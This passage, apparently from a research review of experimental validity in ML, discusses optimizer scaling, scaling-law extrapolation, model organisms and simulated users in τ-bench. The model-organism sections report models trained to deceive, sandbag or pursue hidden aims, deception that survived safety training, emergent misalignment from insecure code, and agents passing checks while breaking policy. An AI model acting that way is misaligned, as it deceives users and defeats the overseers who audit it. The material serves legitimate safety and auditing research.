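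No optimizer reached the claimed twofold speedup over AdamW. The fastest were all matrix-based, and they were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest model and about 1.3 times as fast on the next two. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast. Wen and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon. It predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

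Stopping a comparison of two optimizers early can also mislead, because developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and the optimizers' loss curves can cross several times as they do.

### Adjusting the settings as the model grows

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. In their experiments, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (another matrix-based optimizer) stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then used two rules to adjust its settings for the larger ones.

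The first rule, the maximal update parametrization, sets the learning rate so that a training step changes a layer's output by about the same amount however wide the model is. A layer multiplies its input x, a list of d_in numbers, by the matrix W to produce d_out numbers, so a step that changes W by ΔW changes the output by ΔW·x.

With Adam-type optimizers, each entry of the weight update ΔW has a size of about η, the learning rate. The update changes each output by a sum of d_in terms, where d_in is the layer's input width. These terms tend to have the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to η × d_in. To keep the change constant as the layer gets wider, η has to shrink as 1/d_in.

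Muon adjusts the update matrix so that it roughly preserves the length of the layer's input x. If the entries of x have a typical size of 1, that length is √d_in. With learning rate η, the update therefore changes each of the d_out outputs by about η√(d_in/d_out). To keep this change the same size as the model grows, η should scale as √(d_out/d_in), so it can stay the same for square matrices of any size.

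The other rule covers weight decay. Qiu and colleagues found by experiment that the fraction by which each step shrinks the parameters, ηλ in the formula above, should fall in proportion to 1/width. AdamW follows this rule when λ stays fixed, because its η already falls as 1/width. Muon's η stays the same in most layers, so the researcher has to lower λ. If the width triples from 512 to 1,536 and λ doesn't change, Muon's weight decay becomes three times too strong. Keeping λ fixed therefore puts Muon at a growing disadvantage to AdamW as models grow.

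When Qiu and colleagues left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as the models grew, the speedups quickly disappeared. When they scaled both of Muon's settings as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x. They also found that doubling or halving the recommended settings never improved the larger models' loss.

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
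|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1.2 billion parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Text per parameter | 20 to 160 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Text per training step | At least 400,000 tokens | About 120,000 tokens |
| Settings for the largest model | Formulas fitted to smaller models | Scaling rules applied to the smallest model's settings |
| Muon's speedup at that size | About 1.1 | About 1.4 |

The dispute is over a small difference in loss. Qiu and colleagues note that loss can fall as slowly as compute to the power −0.05, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. By the same formula, speedups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1.2% in loss, and slightly wrong settings could easily raise the loss by that much.

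Muon's weight decay is a plausible cause. The learning rate was the only Muon setting that Wen and colleagues retuned for larger models. Lowering it both shortens the steps and weakens the decay, so retuning it can't correct one without changing the other. But the two experiments also differed in their data and in the amount of text per step, so comparing them doesn't prove this explanation.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in the original setting, replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with the new rule was 20 to 30% faster. Much of the decline in Muon's advantage therefore seems to come from how researchers scaled it up rather than from a limit of Muon itself.

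A developer who sees a gain fade with size should check the settings before giving up on the method. The developer has to check them on the larger models, because a small model can't show whether a scaling rule works. Xin predicted the best settings for a 15-million-parameter model from two smaller ones, and the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. The error worsened ordinary Muon's result by 0.0014 bits per byte and the new version's by 0.0020, which is a large part of the 0.0051 gap between them.

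Some settings transfer without any adjustment. Model merging combines several fine-tuned models by adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to each, each multiplied by a weight. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) ranked many sets of these weights on a 600-million-parameter language model and on a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.90, but only 0.58 for one pair of vision models.

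### Tests on larger models

Later experiments suggest that Muon's advantage continues well beyond 1.2 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 and 8 billion were active. On the 30-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of text per step, Muon reached a lower training loss. The model trained with Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics tests, against 79.7 with AdamW, and tied on programming. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used twice as much text per step as AdamW and still reached a lower loss. The Muon version scored higher on programming, 63.5 to 59.0, but lower on mathematics, 80.8 to 84.0.

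These runs are good evidence for the existence and direction of the gain in large models, but weaker evidence for its magnitude. Khona and colleagues didn't tune each optimizer separately. They set Muon's learning rate so that its typical update matched AdamW's, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect, and gave every optimizer the same weight decay. The measured gain could therefore be too large or too small.

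Wen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with their new version of Muon, and its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. They chose the settings for both runs by hand. An earlier forecast had ordinary Muon falling behind at 7 billion parameters. None of these experiments shows that happening, but they don't test the forecast directly because the models or the optimizer differed.

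In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps on all four image and video generation models, which ranged from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But AdamW reached intermediate loss levels sooner in clock time, so Muon's extra time per step still mattered at 15 billion parameters.

Some developers have adopted Muon for very large models. Xin reports that Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4 as another example. These examples show that Muon works at that scale, but measuring how much it helps would require a matching run with AdamW.

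A fault that causes minor problems in a small model can also make training fail in a larger one. To save time, the standard version of SOAP updates part of its calculation only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the latest gradient when it does. Khona and colleagues found that this made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model spike early in training, but the model recovered. At 8 billion parameters, the same fault made training diverge, meaning that the loss rose out of control. Updating at every step with the latest gradient fixed the problem. The small model's early spike was a warning, but a team that looked only at the final loss could have missed it.

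### Extending a trend beyond the data

When a developer can't afford to test a method near full size, it can try to extrapolate. A scaling law for loss often has the form

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit, together with L₀, to the results of small runs. They then put the size of the large model into the formula, on the assumption that the same curve continues.

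The speedups of Wen and colleagues show how much can depend on that assumption. Take just two points, 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A straight line in the logarithm of size passes through both:

S = 1.1 − 0.278 × log₁₀(N/1.2)

with N in billions. So does a power law in the excess over 1:

S = 1 + 0.1 × (N/1.2)^−0.558

| Parameters | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
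| 0.1 billion | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 12 billion | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| 120 billion | 0.54 | 1.01 |

Muon falls behind AdamW at about 2.7 billion parameters and is clearly harmful at 12 billion if its speedup follows the straight line, but it always helps a little if the speedup follows the power law. Both curves fit the two points perfectly, so the data can't show which is right. The power law can't give a speedup below 1 at any size, so choosing it rules out harm in advance. This example only illustrates how the choice of curve determines the answer. Neither curve is a forecast for Muon, and the measured speedups of about 1.3 at 300 and 520 million parameters lie above both.

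More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lourie and colleagues used small models to study whether a transformer, the standard design for language models, should rescale its signals before each block of calculations (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They tried at least 128 random hyperparameter settings for each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Pre-norm scaled better over that range. When they extended the curves to larger models, the winner depended on what they assumed about the irreducible loss, which is the loss that remains however large the model gets. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design could have its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared one value.

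They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at model sizes close to those tested, where the curves are reliable. Most developers had already settled on pre-norm after several years of debate. This is a sensible way to use small experiments, because a clear advantage that holds or grows across several well-tuned sizes is better evidence than the point where two extrapolated curves cross.

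The small models do need thorough tuning. With only 4 random settings at each size, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law, and 16 were still too few for a reliable estimate. The law was clear with 64 settings, but the estimate was accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarest for the smallest models, so a light search is most likely to miss them there. The measured loss for those models is then too high, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

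### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss usually changes smoothly with model size because it averages many small improvements over a huge number of tokens. A task score can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the problems. At 70% per step it solves 2.8%, and at 90% it solves 35%.

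Suppose a new training method adds 5 percentage points to a model's chance of getting each step right. On a test of 500 ten-step problems, a small model that starts at 50% per step would go from solving about 0.5 problems to about 1.3, a gain too small to distinguish from chance even though the method helped. A large model that starts at 90% per step would go from about 174 to about 299.

Scoring the small model by the probability it gives to correct steps would help here, as it did for choosing data, but Lourie and colleagues note that such measures remove only some of the irregularity in task scores. These measures can't help when a method depends on an ability that the small model lacks. For example, a model that can't write a proof can't learn to find errors in its own proofs. Every variant of a method that teaches this skill would score about zero, so researchers couldn't use the small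 model to rank the variants.

Irregular trends are common on real tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss, and found that a simple scaling law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Some abilities emerged suddenly, and some tasks showed inverse scaling, where larger models did worse. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

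Part of the difficulty comes from fitting the same kind of curve to every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on tasks and model families not seen in training. However, an average error of this size could still be larger than the difference between two good training methods.

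An optimizer's gain in loss may also be too small to improve benchmark scores. When Wen and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the most text, AdamW averaged 67.2 on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 67.0, although Muon had the lower loss. Loss is therefore the better proxy outcome for comparing optimizers on the same data.

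## Substitute interventions and behaviour trained in on purpose

Teams that work on the full-size model usually can't afford to pretrain it again for every test, so they make a cheaper change to the finished model. In the notation above, they want to know τ(a, y; ψ) but measure τ(a′, y; ψ). Repeating the experiment only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong effect, so it doesn't remove this threat to construct validity.

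### Fine-tuning in place of pretraining

Privacy researchers test whether an attacker could extract private text from a model or tell that the model was trained on it. Unlearning researchers try to make a model forget particular texts. Both groups often fine-tune a model on the texts for several epochs (full passes over the data) before testing it. König and colleagues cite experiments and theory in which leakage rises with the number of epochs, so these tests tend to overstate leakage from pretraining, where the model trains on the text once and has time to forget it.

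The experiment can still support some conclusions because the error has a known direction. If attackers recover almost nothing from a model after ten epochs of fine-tuning, they would probably recover even less if the model had seen the text once in pretraining. But if they recover a lot, the leak from pretraining could still be small. A developer that assumes the high figure also applies to pretraining may give up performance for protection it doesn't need. Similarly, an unlearning method that fails on heavily memorized text may still work on text that the model saw once.

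A closer substitute is to take a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, add the private text once among ordinary text, and continue training. This takes more compute than fine-tuning, but it reproduces both the single pass over the private text and the later forgetting of it.

### Estimating a benchmark score from a few questions

Proxy outcomes can similarly change the question being studied. Methods that predict a benchmark score from a few of its questions often rely on source models, which are older models whose answers to every question are already known. The method in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) first gives the new model a common set of questions and finds the source models that answer most like it. It then chooses more questions to suit the new model and estimates its score on the full benchmark.

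*Anchor Points* (2023) includes a simpler method, which finds the source model most similar to the new one and uses its answers as the prediction. Ten random questions were enough to find a source model that predicted the new model's answers nearly as well as the closest match on the whole benchmark. But predictions based on source models were less accurate for new models that answered unlike any of the sources.

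The best new model is likely to be an outlier, because it correctly answers questions that the source models got wrong. Suppose the best source model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a new model gets those 800 and another 100. The simple method matches the new model with that source model and predicts 800. It can never predict a score above the best source model's. More elaborate methods are less rigid, but a similar bias may help explain why they also fail for the strongest models.

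A plain random sample doesn't systematically pull the best model's score down toward those of its predecessors, but it is noisier. On 100 random questions, the new model would score 90% on average, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, which is too imprecise to separate two closely matched models.

### How researchers make model organisms

Model organisms are proxy treatments too. Researchers worry that ordinary training could make a model deceive its users or sandbag, which means deliberately do badly on a test. They can't produce such accidents on demand, so they train a behaviour in on purpose and study the result. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies to learn about other species. There are four common ways to make one:

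- **Transcripts.** The model trains on example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trains on invented articles, advertisements and other texts that present the behaviour or a false belief as fact.
- **Preference training.** The model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and learns to prefer the one that shows the behaviour.
- **Prompting.** The researcher leaves the model's parameters alone and simply instructs it to behave that way.

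The usual method of preference training, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises the loss

−log σ(β[Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ(y) is how much the log-probability of response y has risen since training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Suppose two cake recipes differ only in the oven temperature. The wording they share affects both Δ terms about equally and mostly cancels out, so training mainly changes the temperature. Training on a transcript instead raises the probability of every word in it, including its style.

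The main advantages of a model organism are control and a known right answer. Researchers choose the behaviour and its trigger, and can compare the organism with the same model before that training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game in which teams discovered a model's hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored its answers. The organisers had trained the aim in, so they could confirm that the teams were right. If a team searches an ordinary model and finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model had no hidden aim or the team missed it.

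But the training may also make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who compared organisms with the original models by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The average difference in activations was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. An interpretability method, which looks for information inside a model, could therefore do well on organisms by detecting traces of narrow training that a naturally arising behaviour might not leave.

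### The Model Organism Lottery

To see how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues made 61 organisms from two open models of about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks. Some gave false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F or using a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Others favoured Italian dishes when discussing food, and the rest mentioned submarines when discussing military subjects.

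The researchers used seven training methods. Six trained a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated text. The seventh, integrated training, was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's training data are public, so they could repeat its original preference-training stage with the quirk worked into less than 2.5% of about 380,000 pairs. For Gemma, they added a similar stage to the finished model.

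A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and amount of data to make each quirk about equally frequent across methods. In most versions, the quirk's frequency was within 6 percentage points of its frequency in the integrated version. The integrated OLMo organisms gave false facts in 30.6% of answers about cakes, favoured Italian food in 11.5% of answers about food, and mentioned submarines in 80.5% of answers on military subjects. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

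The researchers also checked that ordinary output didn't give the quirk away. A language model that read samples of it could rarely guess the quirk, except for the submarine organisms trained on documents, which they left out of the main results. They then tried four interpretability methods, mainly by comparing an organism with the model it came from:

- **Activation oracles** are language models that researchers have trained to describe another model's activations in words.
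- **Activation steering** adds the average difference in activations to the organism's own activations as it writes, which exaggerates what training changed.
- **The logit lens** converts activations at one layer directly into probabilities for tokens.
- **The Jacobian lens** does the same, but corrects for differences in how layers represent information.

For oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to work it out from the results. For the two lenses, a judge that did know the quirk picked out the relevant tokens, so those scores show that the information was there but don't show that an investigator would have recognised it.

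The training method strongly affected all four. The table shows logit-lens results for the submarine quirk in OLMo. Each score is the total probability on relevant tokens, averaged over positions in the text.

| Training method | Answers with quirk | Score, second-to-last layer | Score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
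| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the logit lens made the quirk about 20 times more visible after unmixed transcript training than after integrated training, although the transcript-trained organism showed the quirk slightly less often in its answers. One layer earlier, that organism had the lowest score of the five. A researcher who made only one organism and looked at only one layer could conclude that the logit lens works very well or hardly at all.

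Integrated organisms were usually among the hardest to read with oracles and steering. But integrated training requires the original training data and took about four hours on four high-end processors, compared with half an hour on one for the other methods. Distillation made difficult organisms with less compute. It trains a clean model (the student) on responses written by an existing organism (the teacher). The researchers made 96 students, always using different base models for student and teacher, because hidden traits can pass between models with the same base even through text unrelated to those traits.

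| Organisms | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated organisms only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained organisms | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained on preference pairs after release | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated organisms | 4.8% |

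Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary responses, so it may pick up the quirk without that style. But distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, since students of prompted organisms were relatively easy to read. However, some of these students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, which makes the comparison less clear.

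Random variation probably doesn't explain the differences. The researchers retrained the OLMo cake organisms with the data in two other orders, and the scores changed far less than they did between training methods. But the researchers didn't repeat this for the other quirks, and the cake quirk was hard to read in general, which left less room for scores to vary.

No simple rule predicted which organisms would be easy for the oracles to read. Mixing in unrelated text, a common way to make organisms more realistic, clearly reduced the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. For the submarine quirk, newly generated training data made the organisms harder to read than data adapted from existing sources. The ranking of training methods sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma.

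These were small models with harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to deception in a frontier model. But if a method's success rate doesn't transfer between two model organisms with the same quirk, there is little reason to expect it to transfer to a behaviour that arose naturally.

### Making more realistic organisms

One response is to check the organism's other behaviour as well as the planted behaviour. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. Some organisms lose this ability. For example, one of the cake organisms repeats itself when answering ordinary questions, while another that gives false baking advice equally often answers them normally.

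They propose comparing every organism with its base model on three criteria. The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise, keep its general knowledge and conversational ability, and have natural-looking reasoning and activations. To test the reasoning, a judge model tries to distinguish the organism's worked solutions to mathematics problems from the base model's. An accuracy of about 50% means that the judge can't tell them apart.

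Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend preference training over training on example answers, and advise against routinely mixing in general chat data. They also recommend merging the organism partway back toward its base model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the base model's parameters and W₁ for the organism's. At q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and at q = 0 only the base model remains. The aim is to find a q in between that keeps the behaviour but removes much of the accidental damage.

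They tested this advice by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions. One bias favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third low doses for Asian patients. For all three biases, preference training preserved more of the model's medical accuracy than training on example answers did, by between 0.10 and 0.17 on a scale where the base model scores 1.

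Mixing in chat data made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The organisms picked up the style of the added text. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Mixing may still help in other cases, because these organisms already had natural-looking activations and so lacked the problem that mixing is supposed to fix.

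Merging gave the best combined score on the realism measures for each bias. One organism with the age bias gave the biased answer in 72% of relevant cases before merging and in about 75% at q = 0.8. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to be useful. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 of the base model's level toward 0.97, and the naturalness of the reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1.

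Preference training also improved 80 existing model organisms that followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Before this training, they scored 85.7% as high as the base model on conversation and 46.7% as high on natural reasoning. Both scores rose significantly afterwards.

There is much less evidence that these improvements make an organism a better test of interpretability methods. Wang, Bau and Wallace had an AI auditor investigate 163 of the medical organisms and found that the relationship between realism and detectability depended on the bias. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in organisms with higher medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49), but for the gender bias it revealed less in organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40).

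They also re-examined 19 organisms from the Lottery and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This is compatible with the finding that realistic organisms are often harder to read, because the two groups of researchers mean different things by realism, and an organism can be realistic in one sense but not the other. Szablewski and colleagues made the training process more realistic, while Wang, Bau and Wallace looked at how closely the finished model resembles its base.

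All these relationships are correlations, and none of the experiments included a model that had acquired the same bias naturally. Comparing the model organisms with such a model would directly test whether better organisms predict how well interpretability methods work on real problems. For now, following the recommendations is a sensible way to avoid obviously damaged organisms.

### How robust emergent misalignment is

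Some model organisms behave badly in ways that their makers didn't directly train. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, with bad medical or financial advice. A common test is to ask a model eight harmless questions several times and count the answers that a judge model rates as both coherent and harmful.

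The effect has appeared in many models, but some claims about how it works or how to reverse it have proved less robust. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied realignment, which means training a misaligned model on good examples to restore its behaviour. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Realignment seemed fast and lasting, because 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misbehaviour and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

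The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again. The original experiment had changed both the length and the safety of the answers, so it couldn't show which was responsible. Rao and colleagues used one model and mainly one dataset, and they stress that their result doesn't mean emergent misalignment is absent.

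Other evidence suggests that realignment can still work well. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They misaligned models on one dataset and then trained them on good examples from each of the 12. Most of the good datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero, even when the task was different. The study didn't test whether the repair survives another round of harmful training, which is where answer length misled Rao and colleagues.

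The harmful behaviour spread less evenly than the repair. It carried over more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. A test that varies only the subject, such as by switching from medical to financial advice, could therefore make the misalignment look more general than it is.

A possible treatment for one misaligned model can also make another worse. Earlier researchers had computed a "misalignment direction", a pattern in a model's activations associated with harmful answers. The directions from models with different training data looked similar, which suggested a common cause. The measure of similarity is the cosine

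cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|)

which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Most values in the earlier work were above 0.8.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this agreement depended on which datasets they compared. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were practically unrelated.

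The researchers then removed each direction from the activations of the model trained on bad medical advice. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation, this replaces h with h − (h·v)v. Removing the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. Both organisms came from the same base model, so differences in size or architecture can't explain the failure. The experiment involved only one pair of models, but it shows that a direction taken from one organism isn't a safe general remedy.

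Li and colleagues also found that misalignment fell by about half on average when they presented the same training content as code instead of advice. A trained model misbehaved more on prompts that its base model represented as similar to the training data. Across four models, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.75.

Prompting the base models to act evil didn't reproduce this pattern. The correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across models. A prompted organism is easy to make, but these results suggest that it is a poor substitute for a trained one for predicting where misbehaviour will appear.

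### What a planted behaviour can establish

A model organism is strong evidence that a behaviour is possible, because one example disproves the claim that it can't happen. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively under certain conditions, and the deception survived later safety training. The result shows that safety training doesn't always remove deception. It doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such deception, because the researchers trained it in on purpose.

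A model organism also can't show how common a behaviour is, because its makers choose the frequency. The submarine quirk appeared in about three-quarters of relevant answers because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until it did, and less training would have made it rarer.

Detection rates need similar caution, but they can help researchers decide what to test next. An interpretability method that fails on easy organisms is a poor candidate for finding subtler problems, while one that succeeds across many kinds of organism is worth testing on harder cases. Szablewski and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from any single organism. They recommend using several quirks, training methods and base models, including distilled organisms, and matching how often each quirk appears.

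The strongest results in the Lottery generally came from comparing an organism with its original model, but an auditor of a real frontier model rarely has an otherwise similar copy without the suspected behaviour. The oracles' success rate for the Italian-food quirk varied widely between training methods when a comparison model was available, but was roughly the same for every training method when it wasn't. A researcher who wants to predict how an auditing method will perform in a real audit should therefore also test it without the comparison model.

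## Simulated users and judges in place of people

Many AI products work through conversation, so testing one requires someone to play the user. Developers usually have a language model do this. Some also have a model judge the result, in place of the people whose opinion matters.

### One test episode in τ-bench

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, is a common test of customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In one shop task, a language model is instructed to play Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, Mei wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe Mei as sad, brief and in debt.

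The agent can't see these instructions. It has the shop's written policy and 15 tools for tasks such as looking up orders and changing records in a database. A successful episode goes roughly like this:

1. The simulated customer makes a request, and the agent finds the account and the order.
2. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent explains that Mei has to choose. The return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
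3. The simulated customer chooses the return, and the agent records it in the database.
4. The simulated customer sends a stop signal, which ends the conversation.
5. A program checks that the final database matches the one correct outcome, and that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The program checks only these results, so the wording of the conversation can vary freely, but an agent can also pass after breaking a rule. For example, it could record the return without first asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires.

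### Talking to the agent and rating it

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and a program grades the agent. Other benchmarks use a language model both to talk to the agent and to rate it afterwards. A flaw in the simulated user changes how hard the task is, while a flawed judge gives the same performance a different score.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested language models as both simulated users and judges. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The people also filled in a survey about the agent, and the researchers compared their answers with ratings from language models.

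To summarise the results, the researchers built a similarity index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts describe the conversation: communication style (D₁), how much information the user gives and when (D₂), clarification (D₃), and reactions to errors (D₄). Each is an average of several Dice coefficients, which compare a model's figure M with the human figure H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

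When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's turns. The Dice coefficient for these two rates is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a coefficient of 6.7.

The fifth part uses the calibration error, ECE. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and found the gap at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks. The last part, Eval, is 100 minus the average difference between the model's and people's ratings, as a percentage of the rating scale. The index is

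(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, whose six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3) averaged 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

The index can hide large differences. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first overall despite scoring only 45.1 for style. Dice coefficients compare overall rates, so a simulator that is polite as often as people are would get a perfect score even if it was polite at odd moments.

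### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave other details only when asked. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it answered every part of the same question in full sentences, including that it didn't remember the order number, and the conversation took three turns.

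Simulated customers gave more information early than people did. When something went wrong, they were also more cooperative, while people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves. An agent with a simulated customer therefore gets less practice at working from incomplete information or recovering from a misunderstanding. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

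Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users gave lower success rates than real people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, so a lower success rate alone doesn't show that a simulation is realistic.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person didn't make it more humanlike overall. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for humans, and the similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

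GPT-5.1 also rated the agent too generously, exceeding people's ratings by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The results of the automatic database check also differed from people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the episodes that failed the check to be successful. The check wasn't necessarily wrong every time, because a customer who doesn't know the shop's policy may be happy with a refund that the agent shouldn't have given. A developer may need both the check and the survey, since they measure different things.

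### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* also compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, using GPT-4o as the agent. On all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake a gap this large for an improvement in the agent.

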